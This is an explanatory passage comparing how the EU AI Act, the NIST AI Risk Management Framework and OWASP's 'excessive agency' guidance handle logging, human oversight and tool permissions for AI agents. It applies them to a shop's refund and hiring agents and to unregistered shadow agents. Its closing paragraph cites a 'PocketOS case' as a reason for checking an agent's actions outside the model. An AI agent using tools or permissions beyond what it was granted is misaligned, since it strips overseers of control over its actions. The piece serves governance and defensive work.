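| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Systems must record events automatically; providers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | People must be able to oversee and interrupt the system; organisations that use it must assign trained staff with the authority to do so | No separate duty, but the provider's documentation must describe how the system interacts with other software |
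| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary US guidance | Monitor systems in operation | Define and document oversight | Keep an inventory of AI systems |
| OWASP guidance on "excessive agency" | Voluntary industry guidance | Log and monitor what an agent's tools do | Require approval for high-impact actions | Give the agent only the tools it needs |

The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, since refunds aren't among the listed uses. If the shop let an agent rank job applicants, the rules would apply from December 2027. The Act counts an organisation as a user if it uses the system under its authority, even if its security team hasn't registered the system. A hiring manager's unregistered agent could therefore leave the shop with legal duties it doesn't know about and no logs to show a regulator.

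NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published its framework in January 2023, before agents of this kind were in wide use. The framework recommends an inventory of AI systems and a safe process for retiring them, which fits the problem of shadow agents well. But an organisation could meet the inventory recommendation by listing every agent it runs, without knowing any of the tools those agents can call.

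OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, comes closest to addressing the problem of tools. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models advises developers to remove tools an agent doesn't need, to avoid open-ended ones such as a shell where a narrower tool would do, and to let each tool act only with the permissions of the user it serves. It also recommends complete mediation, in which the system that carries out an action (Railway's API, in the PocketOS case) checks that the action is authorized instead of relying on the model to do so.
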